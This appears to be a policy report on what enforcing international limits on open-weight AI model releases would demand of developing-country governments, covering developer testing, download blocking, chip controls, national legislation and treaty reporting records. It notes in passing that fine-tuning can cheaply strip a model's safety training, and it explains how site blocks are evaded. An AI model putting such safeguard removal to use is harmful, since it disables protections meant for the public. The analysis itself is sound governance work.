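# What enforcing international limits on open-weight AI models would require of developing-country governments

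## What the rules might be and which duties would reach every state

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and alter. No international regime governs the release of such models. Several proposals would create one, and some would impose duties on every state, including states where nobody builds advanced AI. For now, the governments of those states can only work out from each proposal what they might have to do.

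A release regime is a set of international rules on which models developers may publish with open weights and what states must do about the rest. A covered model is one whose release, hosting or use those rules restrict. Nothing close to such a regime exists yet. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) compared the European Union, the United States, China, the United Kingdom and the main international forums, and found no common standard for when a developer may publish an advanced model. The declaration from the Paris AI summit of February 2025 had 64 signatories, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. It endorsed open-source AI without treating advanced models separately.

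*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026. Its main offer to developing countries is access to models. Some of the governments that would be asked to enforce limits on releasing models may therefore have joined an organisation that exists to spread them.

### Why enforcement moves to the copies

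When a company keeps its weights private, users reach the model through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send the model requests. The company can watch for misuse, refuse a customer or switch the model off. Publishing the weights ends that control. Open-weight models come with "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it. Weights are ordinary files, and anyone who holds a copy can make another.

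A developer's built-in safeguards are no more durable. A user who holds the weights can remove these safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the existing model further on a small set of new data, at a small fraction of the original training cost. Some users weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which harmless-looking changes weakened a model's safety training without anyone noticing. Fine-tuning a model, compressing it or merging it with another produces a derivative, which is a new model made from existing ones. Licence terms offer little protection. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

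After a model's release, the developer is the wrong party to order. Cheung and Wang note that once others have modified the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor the regulator can trace them. A state can act only on those who carry, host or run copies. The carriers are internet providers. The hosts include cloud companies, data centres and model hubs, which are websites such as Hugging Face or ModelScope where users download weights.

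Many copies of open-weight models already exist. Hugging Face held more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, and by early 2026 developers had posted more than 100,000 derivatives of one Chinese family, Alibaba's Qwen, there. Uptake has been quick across Africa and Latin America, so many of the files are already in countries whose governments would have to enforce the limits.

Proposals differ in what they would control. A regime could impose only testing or licensing requirements on developers, or it could add duties to block downloads and police hosts. It could also control the chips and training runs used to make new models.

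### Testing or licensing developers

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, set out a position of this kind in July 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It opposed the ban and called instead for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release (alignment is whether a model pursues the aims its makers intend). Less capable models, such as those of start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Critics had accused Anthropic, which keeps its own weights private, of wanting open models banned to protect its business, but the proposal treats both kinds of model alike.

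According to the statement, testing "would need to be global", with the Chinese government on board. Global here has to mean every place where someone might publish a sufficiently capable model, so the rules could reach even states with no advanced developer. Such a state would have nobody to test, but it might still need a short law against releasing untested models, in case a company moved there to avoid the rules elsewhere. A harder case is a local university that fine-tunes a powerful foreign model and uploads the result. If the rules define "developer" broadly enough to include the university, countries that train nothing from scratch would also have a testing duty.

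On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Chinese companies may not export technologies on the catalogue's prohibited list and need a licence to export those on its restricted list, as CGTN (2025) explained of an earlier revision. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the prohibited list would include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. An industry researcher told Global Times that "important" large models would go on the restricted list.

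China's proposed export controls would not apply to technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, and new open-source releases could qualify for automatic licences. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* also reports that the controls on model exports would cover installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad, but not access through APIs, apps and websites.

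MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the announcement that opened the consultation, also set an interim rule that took effect at once. From 16 October until the revised catalogue comes into force, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies. The duty covers sales of ownership, licences for use abroad and changes of control to a foreign owner, including deals already under way. Exporters must identify themselves, the recipient, the destination country, the technology and its use, and the expected price. These requirements suit a contract better than a public upload, which has no single recipient and no destination. Nonetheless, ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) relays a report of 22 October, from an account affiliated with state media, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas.

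All of these duties fall on Chinese exporters, so a government in Africa or South Asia would have nothing to enforce. It could lose access to some weights, though, because the supplier would need a licence before a ministry could run a restricted Chinese model on its own servers. The ministry could still use the API, but it would then depend on a foreign company that can cut it off, and governments want weights in large part to avoid that dependence. However, 谢 and 黄 (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, written for the state news agency Xinhua, that China's commerce ministry promised easier terms for exports that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization need for capacity-building and technology sharing. The commerce ministry also said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

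Beijing could tighten the terms later. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July 2026 Reuters report that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models. Chinese legal scholars have also proposed firmer rules. Cheung and Wang describe a three-tier scheme from Chen Bing of Nankai University, which would bind only developers. Basic models would need a simple filing, frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment, and technology that bears on national security would in principle not be released openly.

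### Adding duties for those who carry and host copies

Testing at the source will not catch every model. A developer outside the rules may publish one, or a thief may leak a private model's weights. Enforcing limits on these models would require tracking copies of their weights as they spread.

No government has agreed to rules of this kind, so the duties have to be inferred from what enforcement would involve. Some international body would keep a list of covered models. Each party would need a national authority to carry out the regime's duties at home and answer to the other parties. That authority would pass the list to internet providers, which would block the download pages, and to hosting companies, which would take down copies. It would also have to deal with derivatives, because a covered model that someone has fine-tuned and renamed is a different file with much the same abilities.

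These duties would reach even a country that has never trained a model, because every state has internet providers and most have someone who rents out servers.

American law offers little to copy. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a US rule of January 2025, would have required export licences worldwide for the weights of advanced closed models, but it did not cover published weights. The US government rescinded it two days before it was to take effect. Cheung and Wang concluded in August 2026 that the United States had no legal tool for controlling published weights.

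Anthropic objected to the proposed American ban, arguing that bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. The same objection applies to duties on hosts, because a data centre that obeys a removal order is probably not where the dangerous use would have happened. It applies less to blocking downloads, which requires at least some extra effort from any casual user. The record of website blocking is better evidence of how much effort than any argument about AI.

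### Controlling chips and training

Hardware is easier to count than files. An engineer at Zhipu, a Chinese developer, told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run them at a scale that would threaten China's security. Zhipu publishes weights, so the engineer has a stake in this view, but large models do need expensive chips.

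Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a complete draft treaty on this basis, with fifteen articles and a commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation concerned that AI far smarter than people would plausibly cause human extinction. The treaty is meant to prevent such AI from being built, and open weights are a side issue in it. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a dialogue and an incident channel for advanced AI, but this is far short of a treaty. The draft is useful here because it is specific enough for a government to see what it would have to do.

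The draft uses two units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOPs it uses. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. Scher and colleagues define it by the chip's peak speed, 990 trillion operations a second in a standard 16-bit number format. Real training runs fall well short of that speed, so a fair working figure is 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of the peak.

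The thresholds are based on how long a small cluster would take to reach them. At the working figure of 4 x 10^14 operations a second each, sixteen H100-equivalents perform 6.4 x 10^15 operations a second, so a run of 10^22 FLOP takes them about 18 days.

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report and no approval | Less than 18 days |
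| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, new model | Report in advance; written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site | 18 days to 5 years |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, further training of an existing model | The same | 18 days to 6 months |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, further training of an existing model | Prohibited | More than 6 months |
| Above 10^24 FLOP, new model | Prohibited | More than 5 years |

Scher and colleagues get shorter times, about a week for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24, because they assume a faster 8-bit format and chips running at half their peak. By either estimate, a cluster of this size can reach the monitored level fairly easily but would need years to reach the prohibited level. They therefore set the chip threshold at this size. Any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents that is in one place or works as one network is a "covered chip cluster" and must be kept in a facility that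 the government has declared. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own more than that.

The 16-chip limit might have to fall. The paper cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued, an equally strict limit would be about five chips after one year and fewer than two after the next, and inspectors would have to check office computers. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training much more efficient. The paper calls this ban regrettable but necessary, and without it the limits would become ineffective within a few years.

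Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with public weights. They judge it infeasible to stop people from using those models but feasible to stop large modifications. No article requires a state to block a download or delete a copy.

Ordinary fine-tuning also falls below the reporting threshold. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens therefore takes about 4 x 10^19 FLOP, less than 1/200 of that threshold. A run of that size could be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

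The concession depends on existing models being fairly safe to run. The paper acknowledges that if someone had already trained a model whose use alone could cause catastrophic harm, governments would have to control use too, by more invasive means. That assessment was based on the models of August 2025. Developers have since published stronger ones, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which ranked first on a front-end coding leaderboard in July 2026, days before the company released its weights. Negotiators starting now might well combine chip controls with the blocking and hosting duties that this draft omits.

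Each party to the treaty would have to register its covered clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. It would have to give 14 days' notice before any AI chips moved and wait for approval. It would also have to accept continuous on-site monitoring of declared facilities, and would have 24 hours to admit a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site elsewhere. A domestic agency would keep in touch with researchers working near the forbidden topics and penalize those who worked on them. Governments would first have to find the chips, which is a separate task. The proposal's own timetable schedules the registration of 16-chip clusters for the second year, well after the 120-day deadline in the treaty text.

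An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would control all this. It would set policy by consensus, hold a veto over the technical body that runs the system, and be able to amend the treaty without the consent of other parties. In urgent cases, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds for 30 days. Council members would pay the regular budget, so a poor country would owe no dues, but it would still have to pay for its own agency.

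Staying out of the agreement would be worse for a state than joining. Parties would generally refuse to sell it AI chips, and would need authorisation to sell it any other chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. It could still rent monitored chips abroad through the cloud, though Scher and colleagues mention ending that too. If it pursued prohibited work, it could face sanctions and, as a last resort, force. A state leaving the agreement would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its covered clusters.

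### The duties side by side

For a country without an advanced developer, the choice of design settles most of the burden before anyone considers its budget or its police.

| Duty | Testing or licensing developers | Adding carriers and hosts | Controlling chips and training, as Scher and colleagues draft it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and national authority | At most a short law against untested release | Powers over internet providers and hosts; an authority to issue orders | Criminal or civil penalties; an agency for chips, training and research |
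| Reporting | Almost none | Blocks, removals and known derivatives | Register of clusters, updated every 90 days; notice of training above 10^22 FLOP |
| Blocking downloads | None | All internet providers | None |
| Hosting of published models | None | Find and remove covered models and derivatives | None |
| Fine-tuning | None, unless the result counts as a new model | Act against derivatives of covered models | Approval above 10^22 FLOP; ban above 10^23 |
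| Data centres | None | Comply with removal orders | Declaration, continuous monitoring, challenge inspections |
| Movement of AI chips | None | None | 14 days' notice and approval |
| Research | None | None | Ban on listed topics |

A hypothetical lower-middle-income country of 30 million people helps show the differences. It has 60 internet providers, one university computing cluster and four commercial data centres, one of which is foreign-owned. No company there trains advanced models. These figures are assumptions, chosen to be ordinary.

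If the regime only tests developers, a state with no AI developers would have nobody to regulate, and one official could handle the correspondence. The regime would affect the state's universities and ministries through the models that foreign developers chose, or were allowed, to publish.

Duties on carriers and hosts would apply to all 60 internet providers, including small rural ones, and to any of the five computing sites that rent out space or serve files. The authority would be writing to companies that have never dealt with an AI regulator and may not know what a model weight is.

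Under chip controls alone, the rules again leave out the 60 providers and cover only the five sites. A small purchase can then change what a site owes. Suppose the university owns two servers with eight H100s each. That makes 16 chips, which is not above the limit, so the university owes nothing beyond the ban on forbidden training and research. A third server would bring the total to 24, and the chips would then have to be registered and monitored, with notice given before any were moved. The foreign-owned data centre has no exemption, since the duty covers chips within a state's jurisdiction whoever owns them. The government would have to obtain serial numbers from a company whose management is abroad, and the company could decline unless a statute compelled it to answer.

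## Passing a law, staffing an authority and reporting

A government that joined a release regime would first need to pass a law, because in most countries officials cannot enter a data centre or order an internet provider to block a page under a treaty alone. The drafters' choices determine how much work the authority will have later.

### Defining the covered model and the offence

The drafters would first have to decide which models the law covers. One option is to set a threshold for training compute, as the defunct American diffusion rule did. According to a Brookings essay on open models in Africa, that rule required licences for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A threshold is simple to write into a law, but an official who finds a model file on a local server cannot tell from it how much compute was used to train the model. The file's size shows roughly how many parameters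 the model has, but only the developer knows how much data went into training. A test of what the model can do would be more relevant, but it needs a laboratory that few governments have.

For a state without such a laboratory, the practical choice is a statute that covers whatever is on the regime's international list. The body that keeps the list would publish a fingerprint of each file, a short code computed from the file's contents. But the list would change often, and in many legal systems a criminal prohibition does not take effect until the government has published it domestically. A minister could adopt each update by order in the official gazette. This takes months instead of days if nobody is responsible for it.

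Fingerprints are also easy to evade, since changing one of a model's billions of numbers produces a different fingerprint. The law therefore has to address models derived from other models. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) gives the example of Sunflower, a multilingual language model from Uganda built on Alibaba's Qwen 3.

If the regime listed Qwen 3, a law covering every derivative would make it an offence to publish Sunflower, which is derived from it. If the law covered only the listed files, anyone could evade it by fine-tuning the model slightly and renaming it. A compromise could cover only derivatives that keep the dangerous ability, but somebody would have to test for that ability, so the state would need the laboratory after all. Developers can sometimes switch to a different base model. Sunflower's developer used Google's Gemma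 for newer work, though Munga attributes this to practical advantages, such as running on phones and handling speech.

The offence needs to be drafted as carefully as the definition. If hosting a covered model were an offence regardless of knowledge, a company that rents out servers would be liable for covered models in files its customers had encrypted. A narrower offence would be failing to remove or block a named file within a set time after an order. Prosecutors could prove it more easily and companies would find it fairer, but the authority would have to find every file itself. Deliberate publication could carry criminal penalties from the start.

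The statute must also deal with people who downloaded a model lawfully before it was listed. Some will have it on a laptop that never connects to the internet, so a government that banned possession would criminalize people it had no way to find.

### Powers and appeals

The authority would need power to order internet providers to block addresses, and to order hosts to preserve files, remove them and hand over customer records. Providers are the simplest case, because most already hold a licence to which the telecoms regulator can attach conditions. Hosts often need no licence, and a university computing centre may answer only to the education ministry. The authority would also need power to enter premises, normally with a warrant. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets a 24-hour limit for challenge inspections, so a court that took a week to issue a warrant would put the government in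 breach.

A company that loses a product because of a mistaken order needs a way to appeal. A domestic court can cancel the order, but it cannot take a model off an international list, so a successful appeal could put the state in breach of the regime. The law could reduce this conflict by letting courts decide whether a file is the listed model and leaving the government to raise disputes about the listing itself with the international body.

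Appeals also depend on courts that hear cases regularly. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) describes a courthouse in the Solomon Islands that cost a foreign assistance mission millions of dollars, but that the courts used only twice in its first year while a backlog of 800 cases grew. A start-up whose only model is under a removal order could not survive such a delay.

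### Choosing an authority

The government could create an AI agency or give the duties to a body it already has. The telecoms regulator deals with all internet providers, usually collects fees from them and can threaten their licences. Its engineers know networks, but few could tell a covered model from a harmless one. A cybersecurity agency is more likely to employ people who can examine files, and companies may already report breaches to it. But some of these agencies can only give advice, and others belong to the security services, where a company would struggle to challenge a secret finding.

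A new agency would have a clear mandate and staff with no older duties. But it would need offices, a pay scale and a budget before it could issue its first order, and it would recruit from the same small group of engineers and technology lawyers as the other two bodies. Few legislatures could even pass the founding law within the 120 days that Scher and colleagues' draft allows for registering chips.

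For a country with a handful of computing sites, the best authority is probably a small unit inside the telecoms regulator, with a written agreement that lets it borrow technical staff from the cybersecurity agency. If the regime controlled chips, the customs service would also need a role. The telecoms regulator would be a poor choice where it already blocks political websites on ministers' orders, because a new blocking power would encourage more political blocking.

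### What the authority would report

Once it had staff and powers, the authority would have to account for its work to the other parties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses having governments declare how many AI chips they have, where the chips are and what they have been used for. Inspectors could then count the chips and re-run part of the recorded work in a data centre that both sides trust. The paper is largely about how the United States and China could check on each other, and it assumes that any cheating would come from a state with ample resources. In a country with five computing sites, a false declaration is more likely to result from an official not receiving the figures than from deliberate cheating.

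If the regime put duties on carriers and hosts, a declaration would list the laws in force, the blocking and removal orders issued, and the derivatives found. An incident notice would cover a single event, such as the discovery of a covered model on a local server, and include who put it there and what the authority did. Site visits to check these statements are a separate job.

### The record of similar duties

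Most governments already owe reports of this kind about weapons. The closest precedent is UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004. It obliges every state, including those that have never had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to pass and enforce laws that keep such weapons away from non-state actors. It also calls on states to report what they have done, and the 1540 Committee (2025), a body of the Security Council, tracks how many have reported.

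The Arms Trade Treaty requires each party to submit an initial report on its laws and a yearly report on its arms imports and exports. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026) gives the treaty secretariat's latest figures. *The Value of Reporting* (Atwood, Giezendanner and Timmermans, 2023) counts the reports that states owe on how they enforce UN sanctions against North Korea. The OPCW (2025), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, asked members to update their entries on national legislation.

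| Report | States asked | States that sent it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report under Resolution 1540, due October 2004 | 193 | 185 by October 2025 | 1540 Committee |
| Initial report, Arms Trade Treaty | 116 | 94 by August 2026 | Nijs |
| Yearly report for 2025, Arms Trade Treaty | 115 | 70 by August 2026 | Nijs |
| At least one report on North Korea sanctions, 2006–22 | 192 | 130 | Atwood and colleagues |
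| Update on chemical weapons laws, 2025 | 193 | 136 | OPCW |

Resolution 1540 has the best reporting figure, but reaching it took 21 years and repeated reminders, the latest in September 2025. Somalia is one of the eight states that have never reported, according to Kaab TV. A first report also requires little of a government. The 1540 Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting* set no template, and a state may describe steps that it only intends to take. Only 39 states have taken the next step of sending the Committee a voluntary plan for putting the resolution into practice.

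Lack of capacity is a large part of the reason. When the Security Council renewed the 1540 Committee's mandate in November 2022, it recognised that many states still needed help to carry out Resolution 1540, which was then 18 years old. A United Nations summary of a Council meeting in August 2025 mentions nine states that had named a contact point for the first time, and vacancies in the Committee's group of experts. Although 46 states and 20 organisations offer assistance, the Committee received only five requests for it in the year to October 2025. One reason may be that a ministry has to know a good deal about what it lacks before it can ask for help.

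Brookings expected African governments to struggle to meet the conditions of the American licensing rule because they were ill-equipped to guard against AI's use in chemical, biological or nuclear attacks. Resolution 1540 has required the same governments to have laws against such weapons for two decades.

A release regime would require annual or quarterly figures, and the Arms Trade Treaty is the better guide to how governments would report them. By the first conference after each reporting year, governments had submitted 72 per cent of annual reports for 2015 and 61 per cent for 2025. Nijs also gives 87 per cent for 2015, but that includes reports that arrived long afterwards. Governments submitted only 41 per cent of the 2025 reports on time, and of the reports they filed, they kept 30 per cent private.

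States that joined later account for much of the decline. The number of states that owed a report nearly doubled over the decade. In *Ten Years of ATT Reporting*, Stohl and Bramlett (2025) found that 44 of the 53 states that reported on 2015 had also reported on 2024 by October 2025. By then, 23 of the 113 states required to report had never sent an annual report, and 12 of those 23 were African.

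Poverty only partly explains which states report. Of the 41 states whose 2024 reports were missing, 26 were least developed countries, small island states or both. But France's and Austria's reports were missing too, and Benin, Lesotho, Madagascar and Sierra Leone had filed every report they owed, the latest on time. In the North Korean case, Atwood and colleagues concluded that a state's fragility (its political, social and economic weakness) may explain changes in its reporting better than national income does.

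Governments also report more when a subject affects them. African states with one of the world's biggest ports had reported on an average of 5.7 of the eight North Korea resolutions that required reports, compared with 2.3 for Africa as a whole. States with large ports may also have stronger administrations, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Still, a government that sees no link between model weights and its own problems would probably leave the AI declaration until last.

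### Laws that exist only on paper

Sending a report is easier than enforcing a law, and a government can pass a law without ever applying it. The Uruguay Round of trade talks, which created the World Trade Organization (WTO) in the 1990s, shows how this starts. Developing countries took on new duties in customs valuation, intellectual property, and food and plant safety. *The WTO's Special Burden on Less Developed Countries* (Finger 2000) explains why copying rich countries' intellectual property statutes was the default. The agreement allowed alternatives, but a country that wrote its own law had to pay to develop it and then to defend it in WTO proceedings.

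Few poor countries had helped shape the rules. When the talks began, 20 of the 65 developing-country members had no delegation in Geneva. If the United States and China negotiated limits on releasing open-weight models between themselves, the treaty would probably come with a template for national legislation, and an overworked justice ministry would have good reason to adopt it unchanged.

In *Implementation of Uruguay Round commitments*, Finger and Schuler treated carrying out such rules as an investment decision, because a country has to buy equipment, train people and set up systems. By Finger's account, their review of World Bank projects put the cost of three agreements at $150 million, more than a year's development budget in eight of the 12 least developed countries for which they found a figure. Customs reform had some 16 elements, each of which could cost more than $2.5 million.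 Argentina had spent over $80 million on plant and animal health, and Mexico over $30 million on intellectual property. Both were relatively advanced economies, so the poorest countries might have had to pay more.

The $150 million is a poor guide to the cost of AI rules because blocking a website requires nothing comparable to the slaughterhouse rebuilding that Hungary undertook to export meat. The customs case is more relevant. The WTO agreement covered how officials value goods and was written as if the rest of the customs service already worked. Finger argued that following it in the poorest countries would have meant installing computers in border posts that had no electricity or telephone line. An AI law written for large cloud companies could be similarly impractical if it required, say, a rural provider with three employees to scan files automatically.

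Pritchett and colleagues use the term isomorphic mimicry for cases where an organisation adopts the outward form of one that works elsewhere and wins approval for the form whether or not it does the job. In Mozambique, the laws and formal systems for managing public money averaged a B on an assessment framework designed by donors, while practice scored a C. The gap was wider in Uganda, where anti-corruption laws scored 98 per cent and their implementation 51 per cent, according to ESID (2016), a research centre that studies government in developing countries. Uganda's procurement laws met 99 per cent of the requirements of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while capacity, operations and transparency scored 66 per cent.

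Outside pressure can make matters worse. Pritchett and colleagues describe "premature load bearing", in which donors or treaties give a young organisation more than it can handle and so undermine the abilities it was developing. They also calculated that the 15 least capable states, at their average pace since independence, would need 672 years to reach Singapore's level. This forecast is crude because it assumes a constant pace, and some countries do speed up. Even so, negotiators should not expect a weak ministry to grow into its duties before a deadline only months away.

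Copying is sometimes sensible. The same authors accept it where a problem has one technical answer, as with vaccines, but object to it where officials must make many separate judgements. Passing a list of addresses to internet providers is fairly close to the first kind of task. Deciding whether a renamed file derives from a covered model is much closer to the second, and a copied statute would not help an official do it.

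Reports can show signs that a country is not applying its law. In states' reports on the North Korea sanctions, Atwood and colleagues found missed deadlines, vague language and little information about domestic enforcement. Entries that never change are another warning sign. When a state does not answer a request from the OPCW, the organization generally keeps the state's earlier entry, which can therefore stay the same for years whether or not anyone applies the law. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, states have sent only eight updates to the 94 initial reports. If two countries adopted the same model law on AI, their first reports could be almost identical even if both governments reported truthfully.

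A detailed report does not prove that a government is enforcing the rules. China has sent ten reports on the North Korea sanctions, many of them detailed. But an analysis of UN expert reports that Atwood and colleagues cite found far more evasion activity in China than in any other Asian country.

### The workload in the example country

The hypothetical country, with its 60 internet providers and five computing sites, would probably send a declaration every quarter. If each declaration takes 15 working days to collect, check and approve, the four take 60 days a year. If the authority also sends 30 incident notices a year, at two days each, those take another 60. Reporting would then take 120 days a year, or about half the time of one official who works 220 days.

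An official working alone would have to fill in the declarations with whatever the companies chose to send, because producing accurate figures takes lawyers and technical staff. No government has yet run an office of this kind, so the times below are guesses.

| Task | Assumption | Working days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | 4 at 15 days | 60 |
| Incident notices | 30 at 2 days | 60 |
| Technical examination of incidents | 30 at 8 days | 240 |
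| Legal orders | 30 at 3 days | 90 |
| Appeals | 6 at 15 days | 90 |
| Checks on internet providers | 60 at 1 day | 60 |
| Checks on computing sites' records | 5 sites, 4 times a year, 3 days each | 60 |
| Adopting updates to the list | 12 at 2 days | 24 |
| Total | | 684 |

The total comes to just over three posts. Three people could not cover the legal and technical work through holidays, illness and resignations, so a realistic minimum is about five: a head, a lawyer, two technical staff and the reporting officer. The reporting officer could use the spare half-year to check on providers.

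The salaries would be affordable. Five people would cost $150,000 a year, assuming $30,000 a post including overheads. Keeping the two technical staff would be harder, since a bank or telecoms company in the capital could probably pay them more.

The declarations, routine checks and list updates take 204 days even in a quiet year, or a little less than one post. A regime could reduce that by asking less of states with little to declare. Chemical weapons declarations already come mainly from states with relevant industry. The OPCW (2026) lists 66 states with activities to declare for 2025 that met the deadline, and only six that filed to say they had none.

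Incidents account for the rest. Each takes 16 days on these assumptions: two for the notice, eight for the examination, three for the order and three as its share of the appeals. Doubling the number of incidents would raise the workload from 3.1 posts to 5.3. The authority therefore has a reason not to look very hard, since uninvestigated incidents take up no working days and an official can fill in a declaration with all zeros in an afternoon. The other parties could not tell from that declaration whether the country had no covered models or had not searched for any.

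## Blocking access to model download sites

An authority that lacks the staff to search for covered models can still order internet providers to block the websites that offer them. The order takes a few hours to write, and many telecoms regulators already issue similar ones for gambling or piracy sites. But providers usually can't block individual models without blocking the whole model hub, and anyone who obtains a copy despite the block can share it.

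### How a provider blocks a site

A computer opens a web page in three steps, and an internet provider can interfere with each of them. First, the computer looks up the numerical address for the site's name, such as huggingface.co. It does this through the domain name system (DNS), normally using a server run by the user's provider. To block the site, the provider sets that server to return a false answer or none. An engineer can do this by editing a list, without new equipment. However, users can easily get around the block by switching to another company's lookup server.

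China closes part of this gap. *Measuring the Great Firewall's Multi-layered Web Filtering Apparatus* (Hoang and Feamster, 2024) describes machines on the country's international links that watch for lookups of banned domain names and send a forged answer before the real one arrives. The paper rates this method, called DNS filtering, as the least expensive of those China uses.

Once the computer has the site's numerical address, it connects to the site. A provider can configure ordinary routers to discard all traffic to that address, whichever lookup server the user chose. However, many sites share an address with others, which would be blocked too, and a site can avoid the block by moving to a new address.

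The computer then asks for a particular page. If the connection is unencrypted, inspection equipment on the line can read the whole request, and the Chinese system can block a single page because of a keyword. Model hubs, like most websites, encrypt their traffic, which hides the page requested. The site's name usually remains readable because the computer sends it just before encryption starts. If the name is on the banned list, the equipment sends both sides a forged message that ends the connection.

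Inspecting encrypted connections takes more resources than any other blocking method, and even China uses it sparingly. Between February 2022 and September 2023, Hoang and Feamster tested 1.02 billion domains with GFWeb, a measuring system they built. China's filter for unencrypted traffic blocked 943,000 of them, but its filter for encrypted traffic blocked only 55,000. The researchers attribute the difference to the extra resources the second filter needs, which lead the censors to keep it for high-priority sites.

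### Why one model means the whole hub

Every model on Hugging Face has its own page, but the part of the web address that identifies the page is encrypted. An internet provider can see that a customer connected to the site and roughly how much data came back, but not whether the customer downloaded a covered model or a Swahili speech recogniser. To find out, the provider would have to decrypt the traffic, which would require users to install a government certificate on their devices. The certificate would also expose their banking and email.

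A government that wants to block one model at the network level therefore has to block the entire hub. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025. If the regime's list named 50 of them, blocking the hub would also cut off about 40,000 unlisted models for each listed one.

Careless rules can also block unrelated sites. China once blocked every domain name that ended in "torproject.org", the address of a privacy tool, and so blocked mentorproject.org too. According to Hoang and Feamster, such broad matching blocked more than 41,000 harmless sites before the censors corrected it.

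All of a country's internet providers would also have to apply the order, and tests in India suggest that they may not. *India's crude internet censorship regime* (Internet Governance Project, 2026) reports DNS tests of six Indian providers, which together blocked 43,083 domains. The six had only 1,414 of these blocked domains in common, about 3 per cent, although they had received the same orders. The tests did not cover other blocking methods, so the true overlap may be larger.

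The hypothetical country has 60 providers. If each correctly carried out 95 per cent of orders, independently of the rest, the chance that all 60 carried out any given order would be under 5 per cent. At two hours for each of 12 updates a year, the work would take each provider only three working days a year, or 1,440 hours across all 60.

Instead of enforcing the block at each of the 60 companies, the authority could filter traffic at the few large carriers that sell them international capacity. This would make blocking more consistent, but it would also give the government a single point from which to censor the whole country.

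### Asking the hub to act

The hub can be more precise because it can read every request in full. It can delete one model, or block it for users whose network addresses belong to a particular country, and leave everything else available. Either step requires little more from the state than a written request.

Users can get around a model hub's country block with a virtual private network (VPN), which relays their traffic through a server elsewhere so that they appear to be abroad. Deleting a model from the hub stops new downloads from that hub in every country, but doesn't affect downloads from other sites.

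The company also has to agree, and Hugging Face has enforced its own policy unevenly. The policy prohibits models designed to break into systems or generate malicious code. In early October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, that the uploader had marketed for offensive hacking. But *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found other models from the same uploader still on the site, advertised as unrestricted. In July the site held more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored". Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left others.

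Hugging Face has also treated political material inconsistently. 404 Media's *Hugging Face removes singing AI models of Xi but not of Biden* found that the site had taken down models imitating China's president but kept similar ones of the American president.

A small country's ministry could expect less attention from a hub than either of those governments. An agreed international list would help, because the hub could act on it once instead of reviewing separate requests from dozens of ministries. The regime would still need the cooperation of more than one company. Hugging Face is an American company that Nvidia has bought, and Alibaba owns ModelScope, so the US and Chinese governments could both influence what the main hubs remove.

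They could also influence what the hubs offer. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic called the order disproportionate but disabled both models worldwide, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models marks a reversal*. Those were closed models that Anthropic ran itself. A similar order to a hub could not recall weights people had already downloaded, but it could cut off new downloads and updates. A state that left enforcement to the hub would save money but have little say in such a decision.

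### What happened when governments blocked popular services

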